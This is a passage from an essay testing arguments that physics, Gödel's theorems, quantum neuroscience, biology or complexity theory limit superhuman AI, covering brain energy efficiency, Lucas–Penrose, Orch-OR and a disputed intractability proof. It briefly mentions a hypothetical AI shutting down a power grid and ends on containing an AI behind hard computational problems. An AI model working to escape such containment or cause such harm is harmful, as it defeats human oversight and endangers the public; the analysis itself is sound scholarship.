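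Brains use far more energy to send or store a bit than the thermal energy *kT*. According to Karbowski (2024), in *Information Thermodynamics*, sending one bit through a chemical synapse takes about 10⁵ *kT*, and storing one bit in a synapse during learning takes about 5 × 10⁶ *kT*. A physics talk, *Overcoming thermal fluctuations requires large energetic costs for biological computation*, puts the measured energy of transmission between neurons at least six orders of magnitude above *kT* per bit. It attributes this to the need for signals to stand out against thermal noise, which takes a lot of energy because of the shape of the cells and the medium they signal through. A brain may therefore be about as efficient as wet cells allow and still be very far from the limit for computers in general.

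### The dispute over a sudden jump

Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* uses the brain's efficiency to argue against a sudden jump in AI ability. Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain uses roughly a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires, which would leave machines much room for improvement. Cannell answered that the brain is already close to the limit, so an AI that matched its efficiency would have little room left to improve.

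He had three main reasons. Erasing a bit quickly and reliably takes about fifty times as much energy as the Landauer limit. A synapse does something like multiplication using a varying quantity of charge, which takes far more energy than flipping a switch. And wires in both chips and brains lose energy along their whole length.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by a writer who goes by DaemonicSigil, disputes each of them:

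- A reliable bit needs a lot of energy to hold it in place, but the machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit.
- A computer can multiply digitally instead. For two 8-bit numbers, the minimum cost is about a twenty-thousandth of Cannell's estimate.
- Moving a bit has no minimum cost. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance for free, and superconducting wires already exist.

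DaemonicSigil says that if the third point fails in practice because superconductors are awkward to use, the obstacle is an engineering problem that future inventors might get around, whereas nobody will get around the second law of thermodynamics.

Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which erase bits as they go, and that reversible machines could obviously do better one day. Another commenter objected that leaving out this qualifier made the claim sound much stronger than it was. Cannell accepted this and said he should at least write "limits for conventional computation". They did not settle the first point. Cannell maintained that an energy use of *kT* ln 2 applies only to an infinitely slow erasure that fails half the time. He is right that the erasure must be infinitely slow, because pushing a piston quickly heats the gas and wastes energy. But he is wrong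 that it must fail half the time, since pushing the piston slowly all the way leaves the molecule on the left every time.

DaemonicSigil's argument about physics is therefore stronger. Cannell's narrower claim, that nobody has a practical way to make chips a million times more efficient soon, is more plausible. In his summary, reproduced in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, he accepts that reversible computers are possible in theory but expects them to be larger and slower in exchange for their efficiency. He compares himself to someone who calculates that a particular bomb test won't set fire to the atmosphere, and who doesn't have to prove that no future device could.

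But the narrower claim also does less to rule out a jump. Several commenters pointed out that an AI that rewrites its own code gets more out of each operation, and that thermodynamics doesn't limit this gain. Cannell thinks software has limited room to improve too, though he concedes that this argument is "softer and less quantitative". He also doesn't think machines will stop at the human level. He expects mostly smooth but "crazy transformative" progress, leading to a singularity, or runaway technological growth, around 2048.

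### How much room is left

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) tried to quantify the remaining room for AI progress in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a research note for the research group Forethought. They measure this room in "effective compute", where software that does the same job with a tenth of the operations counts the same as ten times as many chips.

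They first estimate the limits of chips by energy efficiency. A joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures at the Landauer limit. They assume ten erasures per 8-bit FLOP, so a perfect conventional chip would perform 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. They put the best chips of early 2025 at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves room for roughly six orders of magnitude of improvement. Only about two of those, a factor of 200, seem reachable with the present kind of chip.

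The allowance of ten erasures is optimistic because it covers little more than discarding the inputs. Carlsmith cites an analysis in which the most efficient standard circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers erases 512 bits. With that figure, the room for improvement shrinks to a little under five orders of magnitude. Real chips also use a lot of energy to move data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* quotes figures in which fetching two numbers from memory takes about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. No law of physics sets this energy use, and engineers reduce it by reusing each fetched number many times, but it makes the last few orders of magnitude hard to reach.

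Building more chips adds another five orders of magnitude on Earth. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity and could use a hundred times more. They then assume that solar power could multiply the economy's energy supply by 3,000. Capturing all the Sun's light with collectors in space would add nine more orders of magnitude. These figures are estimates of how much energy exists, not of whether anyone would cover the land with panels to get it.

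The largest estimate, thirteen orders of magnitude for software, has the weakest support. A person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime of learning. The note assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-6, which did not yet exist, with 10²⁹ FLOP, and that each operation would be as useful as one in the brain. On those assumptions, training would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. The note then added four to twelve orders of magnitude for better data and better algorithms than the brain's, which gave a range of nine to seventeen, and took the middle. The calculation uses no physical law. Nobody knows the fewest operations that a given level of ability requires, so the estimate is a guess about future discoveries.

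Together these estimates leave 24 orders of magnitude of room with energy captured on Earth, and 33 with the whole output of the Sun. The authors call the note rough and express limited confidence in it, but even estimates ten orders of magnitude too high would still leave a lot of room. The estimates don't cover how quickly anyone could use it.

### The argument from energy use

In *The Energy Challenges of Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan argue that energy is an obstacle to superintelligence, which would probably need orders of magnitude more energy than an industrialized nation has. They reason that computers use far more energy than brains for comparable work, and that a superintelligence would have to outdo a large population because people achieve so much collectively.

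Whether that is true on present hardware depends on which estimate of the brain's computation is right. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a machine that performs 10¹³ FLOP per joule needs 100 watts to do it, not counting memory and cooling. Eight billion such machines, one for every living person, would need 800 gigawatts, nearly a quarter of the world's average electricity output. That is a serious obstacle, but a million of them would need only 100 megawatts, less than some data centers use. If matching a brain takes 10²¹ FLOP/s instead, each machine needs 100 megawatts, and eight billion of them would use more power than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

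Simulations of brains can make the energy problem look worse than it is. Karbowski mentions a supercomputer that draws about 400,000 watts to run a "realistic" simulation of brain tissue. But a simulation that copies each part in detail takes much more computation than a program that does the same job. When programmers simulated an old microprocessor transistor by transistor, the simulated chip ran at a thousandth of the original's speed, about a million times slower than the computer running the simulation.

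The argument also depends on efficiency staying at its present level. If chips improved by the factor of 200 that seems possible with current technology, the power needed would fall from 800 gigawatts to 4. Stiefel and Coggan limit their conclusion to current computer architectures and suggest that imitating biology might solve the problem, so their claim is a forecast about engineering. Physics does not rule out human-level thinking at low power, because the brain does it on 20 watts.

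Much of this debate confuses efficiency with total ability. A cyclist uses much less energy per kilometer than a truck, but the truck can carry twenty tons. The food our ancestors could find limited the brain's power supply, and childbirth limited its size. As one commenter on DaemonicSigil's post observed, even if the brain were perfectly efficient, a machine could do more computing by using more power than the brain's dozen or so watts. A data center can use ten million times as much.

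Physics rules out some versions of the claims. It gives no formula for turning computing power into intelligence, and more of the first does not automatically mean more of the second. But no machine can have infinite computing power or erase information without giving off heat. A machine's abilities cannot grow exponentially forever if they depend on computing power, because a quantity that doubled every year would use up Davidson and colleagues' 33 orders of magnitude in about 110 years. And a machine spread across the planet could not think as a single unit at the speed of its chips, because light takes about 67 milliseconds to get halfway around the Earth.

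## Testing against logic and neuroscience: Gödel, quantum minds and living tissue

Physics permits machines a great deal of computation, but some critics think no amount of it can produce a human mind. They base this on a theorem in logic, on quantum events in nerve cells, or on the fact that brains are alive. Each argument counts against superhuman machine intelligence only if intelligence requires what computers supposedly lack.

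### Gödel's two theorems

A *formal system* consists of a precise language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving further statements, all explicit enough that a computer can check any proof. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal system for whole numbers. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves everything, including 0 = 1.

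Kurt Gödel published two theorems about such systems in 1931. In its modern form, the first states that any consistent formal system with enough basic arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statement. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. "This is a proof of that formula" then becomes a claim about two numbers, which arithmetic can express. He used this coding to write a sentence, now called the system's Gödel sentence, that amounts to "no number is the code of a proof of this sentence".

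If the system proved its Gödel sentence, some number would be the code of that proof. The system could confirm this by calculation, so it would also prove that the sentence is false. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the sentence. The sentence states that the system cannot prove it, so the sentence is true.

By the second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove the standard formula that expresses its own consistency. The reasoning in the last paragraph is simple enough to carry out inside the system, so the system can prove "if this system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true". If it could also prove its consistency, it could prove the Gödel sentence, which the first theorem rules out.

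### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued that Gödel's first theorem shows the mind is not a machine:

1. Suppose some machine is a complete model of a person's mind. The arithmetic it produces then matches the theorems of some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
3. The person can see that this sentence is true.
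4. The person can do something the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the mind.

An obvious reply is to add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains, Lucas answered that this only produces a different machine, with a different Gödel sentence. His argument was a method for refuting each proposed machine in turn.

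The third step is the weak one. Gödel proved that the sentence is true *if* S is consistent, and S can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person has to know that S is consistent, and S is supposed to describe the person's own reasoning. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas in conversation before the paper came out.

The objection is easy to miss because people do accept the Gödel sentence of a familiar system such as PA. They do so because they are confident that PA is consistent, and they can support that confidence with set theory, a stronger theory. But a computer that starts from the axioms of set theory can also derive PA's Gödel sentence. To show an advantage over machines, a person would have to recognize the truth of the Gödel sentence of a machine as strong as they are, and they would have no stronger theory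 to support their confidence that the machine's system is consistent.

Lucas replied that people's inconsistencies are mistakes, which they correct once they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would prove any statement. But people can hold contradictory beliefs for years without noticing, and without coming to believe everything. He also suggested that we have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all. Even if he is right, that assumption could be false.

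Paul Benacerraf, another philosopher, added in 1967 that people would also have to know which system they are. A formal system that captured a human mind might be far too complicated for any human to write down its Gödel sentence. C. H. Whiteley had already applied the same kind of argument to Lucas himself in 1962, with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but this hardly shows that their minds are of a different kind from his.

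The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he gave a new version that tries to get around these problems. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a formal system F captures my mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is *sound*, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement that I am F.
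3. A sound system is consistent, so I know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But if I am F, then F′ captures everything I can work out from that supposition, including the truth of the sentence. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

The philosopher David Chalmers reviewed the book in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) and found this second argument much more interesting than the version most critics had attacked. He thought its weakness was in step 2, because the assumption that we know our own reasoning is sound leads to a contradiction by itself. If he is right, step 5 shows only that nobody has such knowledge, and the person may still be a machine.

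Mathematicians also make errors. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-color theorem in 1879, and nobody found the flaw until 1890. Penrose answered that such mistakes are correctable, and that only the truths mathematicians regard as "unassailable" have to be sound. This accounts for Kempe's error, which his colleagues eventually caught by their own standards, but it accounts less well for Gottlob Frege's. Frege based arithmetic on axioms he took to be truths of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that Penrose never makes clear what "unassailable" means. If it means whatever survives all future correction, nobody can tell today which beliefs qualify.

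In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems of a certain kind that are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas thinks Gödel believed the first, but the theorem does not establish which is true. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) reviews the history of these arguments and also finds that the theorems alone do not show that minds are more than machines. The argument uses a proven theorem but fails because it also needs an assumption that nobody has established.

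### Two newer results

A recent theorem appears to revive the conflict. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. The paper calls a system *accurate* if it never gives a false answer, though it may decline to answer, *trusted* if people assume that it is accurate, and *human-level* if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

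In the simplest case, the proof reuses Turing's trick from the halting problem. A program queries the AI about whether that same program always stops, and runs forever only if the AI answers yes. An accurate AI therefore cannot answer yes, so the program always stops. People who assume that the AI is accurate can prove this in a few lines, but the AI can never say so itself.

The theorem is correct for these definitions, but it doesn't separate people from machines. A second AI that assumes the first one is accurate can give the same short proof. The theorem also doesn't apply to an AI that is sometimes wrong, as every human expert is. Panigrahy and Sharan say their aim differs from Lucas and Penrose's. Their result is more relevant to safety guarantees, since it shows that a machine can't match people on every problem if it never errs and people may assume that it never errs.

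Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, attacks the Lucas–Penrose argument by disputing that a formal system cannot prove its own consistency. The standard consistency formula for Peano arithmetic (PA) says that no *x* is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov accepts Gödel's result that PA cannot prove this formula, but he argues that the formula is too strong. PA's axioms cannot exclude strange "infinite" numbers beyond the ordinary ones, so the formula also covers these, although they do not encode real proofs. David Hilbert, who first asked for consistency proofs, was concerned only with actual, finite proofs.

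Artemov describes a procedure for checking proofs in PA one at a time. It measures how complex the formulas in a proof are, defines truth for formulas up to that complexity, and shows that every line of the proof is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, it can't be one of the lines. Each check is itself a proof in PA, and PA can also prove that the procedure always works. Proofs with more complex formulas need stronger definitions of truth, so PA cannot combine all the checks into one proof of the standard formula.

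His conclusion that this dismantles the Lucas–Penrose argument is too strong. PA still can't prove its Gödel sentence, which is the sentence Lucas said a person can see to be true. The checks also reassure only someone who already trusts what PA proves. Artemov himself describes a sham procedure that meets the same formal requirement. Given a proof of 0 = 1, it would use the contradiction to "prove" that the proof did not exist. He excludes such tricks by requiring a real mathematical argument behind the formal one, but someone outside the system has to judge what counts as real. His work does show that PA can reproduce more of the reasoning behind our confidence in PA than most people thought, but Putnam's objection doesn't depend on that result.

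### What machines have proved

A flaw in the argument's logic would not rule out machines being poor at mathematics, but by the end of 2026 they clearly were not. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on a single line, a claim now called the Riemann hypothesis. The positions of these zeros control how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a smooth estimate. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Alpöge chose the overall approach, which adapts an argument that already worked for a simpler relative of the problem, and Claude supplied many of the decisive technical steps.

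The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled it within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Lean's main library, and several separately written checkers accepted every step. Rubinstein ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

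It was part of a much larger set of results. In October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching through cases. Most were general proofs. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls the leading AI systems superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. In mid-2025, the headline news was still that AI systems had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which put them level with the world's best high school students.

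These results refute the popular version of the Gödel argument, that incompleteness keeps machines from doing deep or original mathematics, but they do not refute Penrose. Everything that Lean accepts follows from fixed axioms, so a program that listed every possible proof would reach it given unlimited time. Penrose's position has always been compatible with a machine proving the Riemann hypothesis. He claims that mathematicians can also recognize truths beyond any fixed set of axioms, and proving more theorems from fixed axioms cannot test that claim.

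The results show that a machine does not need this disputed power to outperform mathematicians at much of their work. A machine that takes over proving theorems has the ability that matters for the catastrophe argument, whether or not there is some Gödel sentence it cannot prove.

People and machines are also in much the same position when they check the Riemann proof. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can never accept a false theorem, but that proof relies on set theory, which cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Mathematicians rely on set theory because its axioms seem right and nobody has found a contradiction in more than a century of use, and a machine can rely on it for the same reasons.

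Today's AI systems also do not resemble the machine in Lucas's argument. The chips follow exact rules, but a language model's statements are not the theorems of a consistent system, because some are false. OpenAI withdrew three of its proofs within days, and 14 others needed repairs, though Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics. Gödel's theorems do not limit what a fallible reasoner can come to believe.

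### Quantum events in neurons

Penrose concluded from his argument that the brain must depend on new physics. If mathematicians do something that no computer can do, then some process in the brain must be non-computable, meaning that no computer program could reproduce it, however long it ran. Ordinary quantum mechanics would not be enough. A quantum computer can solve some problems much faster than a conventional one, but it can't solve any additional problems, because a conventional computer can simulate it given enough time.

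He and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff developed a theory called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch-OR. It concerns microtubules, hollow protein tubes about 25 nanometers wide that stiffen cells and serve as tracks for moving material around. The theory has four main parts:

1. The proteins in a neuron's microtubules enter a *superposition*, a quantum state that combines two arrangements at once.
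2. The two arrangements place mass in slightly different positions, so their gravity differs. Penrose proposes that this makes the superposition unstable, and that it collapses into one arrangement after a time of about *ħ*/*E*. Here *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and *E* is the gravitational energy of the difference.
3. The outcome of the collapse is non-computable.
4. Each such collapse, coordinated across many microtubules, is a moment of consciousness and influences how neurons fire.

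Hameroff and Penrose often link these moments to brain rhythms of about 40 cycles a second, so a superposition would have to last around 25 milliseconds. That is a long time in warm tissue, because surrounding molecules interact with the superposition and destroy the quantum relationship between its parts, a process called *decoherence*. Engineers cool many kinds of quantum computer to near absolute zero largely to prevent this.

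In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would decohere in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neurons take a millisecond or more to act, at least ten billion times longer. Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analyzed the wrong model, in which the two superposed arrangements were much further apart than Orch-OR proposes. Their own calculation gave 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They argued that ordered water and a surrounding gel might shield the microtubules and extend this to between 10 and 100 milliseconds.

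The correction about the model is fair, but the corrected time is still at least 250 times too short for a 25-millisecond event. Closing the remaining gap depends on shielding that nobody has shown to work in a living neuron. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stanley Klein also says that neural proteins are floppy and can vibrate in an enormous number of ways, and that Penrose concedes that neurons fire classically.

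Supporters cite several experiments:

- In 2018 researchers found that xenon anesthetized mice less effectively when its nuclei had spin, a quantum property that barely affects its chemistry.
- In 2023 a team found that energy from light travels further along microtubules than standard theory predicts, and that anesthetics reduce the distance.
- In 2024 another team reported signs of superradiance in microtubules, an effect in which many molecules emit light together as a single quantum system.
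- Also in 2024, rats that had received a drug that stabilizes microtubules took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anesthetic gas.

The rat experiment is the most direct evidence that microtubules are involved in anesthesia. But microtubules also carry supplies around the cell, so the drug could have delayed unconsciousness without any quantum effect. The light experiments show that short-lived quantum effects can occur in these proteins, as they do in chlorophyll. None of the four studies detected a superposition lasting milliseconds in a neuron, a collapse due to gravity, or a non-computable process. A search under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, published in 2020, did not find the faint radiation that the simplest model of gravitational collapse predicts, though other versions remain possible.

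Someone who uses Orch-OR to reject superhuman AI as science fiction is relying on the more speculative claim. The claim that machines can outthink people requires no change to the laws of physics. Orch-OR adds a new kind of collapse to quantum mechanics, makes its outcome non-computable, and needs superpositions to survive in conditions where physicists expect them to vanish almost immediately. This does not make Orch-OR impossible, since physicists have not settled how or whether quantum states collapse.

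Orch-OR would not settle the matter even if it were true, because microtubules are physical objects, and engineers who understood them could try to build devices that used the same process. It also isn't clear that the theory explains consciousness. Chalmers objects that it is no easier to see why quantum events in microtubules should produce feelings than why computation should.

### Arguments from living tissue

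Other critics accept current physics but doubt that a program could have a mind. The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument for this in 1980. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but has a rule book for answering questions written in Chinese. The man matches symbols according to the rules and produces answers that a native speaker would accept, without understanding any of them. The man is only following a program, so Searle concluded that following a program cannot be enough for understanding.

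Many philosophers reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rule book and still not understand Chinese. He thought brains produce minds through their particular biology, as stomachs produce digestion. A computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet, and he saw no reason to expect a simulated brain to have experiences.

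The neuroscientist Anil Seth has a more developed version, which he calls biological naturalism. Computer engineers deliberately separate software from hardware so that the same program can run on different chips, but brains did not evolve with that separation. A neuron's activity alters its structure, and its firing depends on its chemical surroundings and energy supply, so it may be impossible to separate a "program" from the brain's living cells.

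Seth also thinks the brain's most basic job is to predict and regulate the state of the body, including its temperature and blood chemistry, because an animal that fails to do this dies. On his account, emotions and the feeling of being alive come from that regulation. A language model also makes predictions, but it has no metabolism to maintain.

Defenders of machine consciousness often ask us to imagine replacing a brain's neurons one by one with silicon parts that do the same job. If the person's behavior never changes, it seems strange that consciousness should disappear. Seth's view suggests that if part of a neuron's job is to keep itself alive, only another living cell may be able to do the same job, and the replacement could never begin. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but no experiment has shown that consciousness requires life, and scientists do not agree on any theory of consciousness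 that would settle the question.

Both arguments concern consciousness or understanding and have little bearing on ability. In Searle's story, the room answers as well as a native speaker. Seth also separates intelligence from consciousness and expects that machines could have a great deal of intelligence without being conscious. Although a simulated storm is not wet, a simulated calculation still gives a real answer, such as a winning chess move. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith do argue that computers can never match human *intelligence*, but they base this on the limits of mathematical models of complex systems.

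### Which objections would limit ability

Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, offer a way to keep these arguments apart. They sort 14 objections to consciousness in digital computers by what the computer supposedly lacks, using three levels from the work of the vision scientist David Marr. The levels also help to show which objections would limit what a machine can do:

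| Level | What the computer supposedly lacks | Examples | Effect on ability if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output | The capacity to give the right responses | A non-computable ability; dealings with the environment that no program can approximate | A real limit on what machines can do |
| Algorithm | The right internal process | Analog signals; the right timing in physical time | None in principle, though a digital substitute might be slow or expensive |
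| Physical makeup | The right material or physical structure | Living cells; electromagnetic fields; quantum properties | None, if a different material can produce the same responses |

Penrose's Gödelian argument belongs in the first row because he thinks mathematicians can do something that no computer can. It therefore threatened the claim about intelligence, which is why its failure matters. Seth's view belongs mainly in the last row. A critic who concludes that "computers will never outperform us" because "computers are not alive" has moved from the last row to the first without an argument.

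Campero and colleagues also grade objections by strength. The mildest objection is that computation alone does not produce consciousness, though a digital machine might still be conscious. The middle one is that building the right structure would be very hard in practice, and the strongest is that building it is impossible. Only the strongest amounts to a claim of conflict with science, and it would still need an established finding to support it. The researchers disagree among themselves about how good the arguments are and recommend spreading one's credence over them.

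Consciousness still matters, because people would have duties toward machines that could suffer. But a machine does not need to feel anything to be dangerous. A program that shuts down a power grid does the same damage whether or not it is conscious. Whether a system can want an outcome without feeling anything is a separate question about goals.

Consciousness would limit the danger only if it did some job in human thinking that nothing else could do. If it did, there should be tasks at which unconscious machines always fail. Researchers could look for such tasks, but neuroscience has not identified any. Mathematical insight was once a leading candidate, but people checked Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis without first having to find out whether Claude was conscious.

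## Testing against complexity theory: hard problems, learning and prediction

Some problems are solvable in principle but would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. Complexity theory, a branch of mathematics, studies how the work a problem requires grows with the problem's size. Some skeptics think it implies a limit on AI's abilities, and one group has published what it presents as a proof.

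### What "hard" means

The halting problem is *undecidable*, which means that no program can give the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time. Particular cases can still be easy. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will clearly stop.

Whether a mathematical statement follows from a given set of axioms is usually undecidable too. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argued on this basis that finding proofs will stay inherently difficult for computers. They added that AI's successes up to then came from brute-force search and concerned logically simple statements, roughly those asserting that some finite, checkable object exists. The undecidability result still holds, but their description of AI is out of date. They listed the Riemann hypothesis among the open questions, and the computer-checked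 proof that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 neither came from brute-force search nor concerned a statement of that simple kind. Undecidability doesn't prevent a machine from outperforming mathematicians, who have never had a method for settling every question either.

Most disputes about AI concern problems that computers can solve, but perhaps only slowly. Suppose one problem takes *n*² steps for *n* items, and another takes 2ⁿ. In the same time, a computer a million times faster can handle a thousand times as many items for the first problem, but only about 20 more for the second. Researchers call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

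Many practical problems seem to be intractable. Suppose a delivery driver wants to know whether any round trip through 20 towns is shorter than 1,000 kilometers. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips, but checking a proposed one only requires adding up 20 distances. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" is quick to check in this way. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP, and the driver's problem is NP-hard. Nearly all experts believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

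An NP-hard problem is hard in the worst case, but typical cases can be much easier. SAT, the problem of finding true or false values that satisfy a long logical formula, is NP-hard. Yet *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, cites a planning program that solved a case with 1.46 million variables and 141 million conditions. NP-hardness also concerns exact answers. By 2007, programmers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length, a difference that would hardly matter to a shipping company.

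### A claimed proof that human-like AI is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have proved that nobody can feasibly build human-like AI by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behavior and can use any learning method, present or future. Each piece of data is a situation *s* paired with something a person did in it, drawn from a probability distribution *D*. They define the engineer's task, which they call AI-by-Learning, as follows.

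Given a number *K* and a way of drawing samples from *D*, find a program *A* of length at most *K* that, with probability at least δ(*n*), satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviors that people might show in situation *s*. The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the score from guessing at random. Both δ and ε can be very small, as long as they don't shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/*n*. If a quarter of all behaviors count as human-like in each situation, the engineer only has to occasionally produce a program that scores slightly above 25 percent.

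That is a very low bar. The proof that no fast method can clear it works by contradiction:

1. In a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives samples that each pair a string of bits with a single further bit. Either some small, fast program predicts the further bit perfectly, or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard.
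2. Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. Run it on these samples many times, and test each program it produces on fresh samples.
3. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If none does, it almost certainly doesn't.
4. The learning method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which contradicts the belief that nothing can.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy". It may look impressive, but careful tests will show that it behaves quite unlike a person. They also think building a mind piece by piece won't help, because a fast way of making and joining the pieces would be a fast way of making the whole.

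Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the proof, which is that it runs the learning method on samples from Perfect-vs-Chance that may have nothing to do with people. A method could learn very well from human behavior and still fail on those samples, in which case the proof reaches no contradiction. The proof works only if the method succeeds on *every* distribution that a computer can sample from quickly.

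Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some such distributions are probably unlearnable. With a good cipher, for example, a short program with a secret key can turn each input into a 0 or a 1 almost instantly, but nobody without the key can predict the result better than by tossing a coin. Human behavior has much more structure than a cipher's output. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow the rules of grammar.

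Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out learning tasks that are known to be learnable. Because the proof uses no facts about human behavior, every step would still hold if one replaced "human-like AI" with "recognizing the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labeled photographs. A neural network learned to do that well in 2012. By the same reasoning, it would be intractable to learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

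Chollet's argument from the no-free-lunch theorem made a similar mistake by counting every possible problem equally. Real learning methods have an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to expect some patterns rather than others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet process a shape the same way wherever it appears, which suits photographs because a cat on the left looks much like a cat on the right. To prove that human-like AI is intractable, someone would have to show that no inductive bias suits human behavior, which would require a mathematical description of human behavior that nobody has.

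A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can follow any algorithm, including a cipher, so some of what they do is unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for such calculations, and that the task may become learnable if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out a secret key, the task stays unlearnable, but another person without the key couldn't predict the result either.

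Van Rooij and colleagues restrict the proof to distributions that a computer can sample from quickly. Guerzhoy says they treat this restriction as significant, but it doesn't help much, because a computer can also quickly produce gibberish that no human would utter. The journal that published the theorem published Guerzhoy's refutation in 2026. Van Rooij and Guest have since repeated the result for psychologists in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. They write there that the sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI, but they don't answer Guerzhoy's objection.

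Even the theorem they did prove depends on a conjecture, since NP-hard problems are intractable only if P ≠ NP (or, for methods that make random choices, if a slightly stronger conjecture holds). Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, builds on this to argue from evolution that if no physical process can efficiently produce creatures that use language, then either P = NP or our own existence is an extremely unlikely accident. This is less convincing than his first objection, because intractability describes how work grows as a problem gets larger, and evolution only had to produce brains of a certain size. But defending the theorem this way means giving up its conclusion about AI, because engineers don't need to solve the problem at every size either.

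No one has established the claimed conflict between human-level AI and complexity theory. That doesn't mean learning human-like behavior is easy, and Guerzhoy doesn't say it is.

### Hard problems as a box

Adams argues that some problems are too hard for any computer, but he doesn't claim that human-level AI is impossible. He concludes that people who want to contain an AI should build barriers out of hard problems, as cryptographers do when they design codes that an attacker can read only by solving a hard problem. He also concludes that even without such barriers, an AI would be surrounded by naturally occurring hard problems, as people are.

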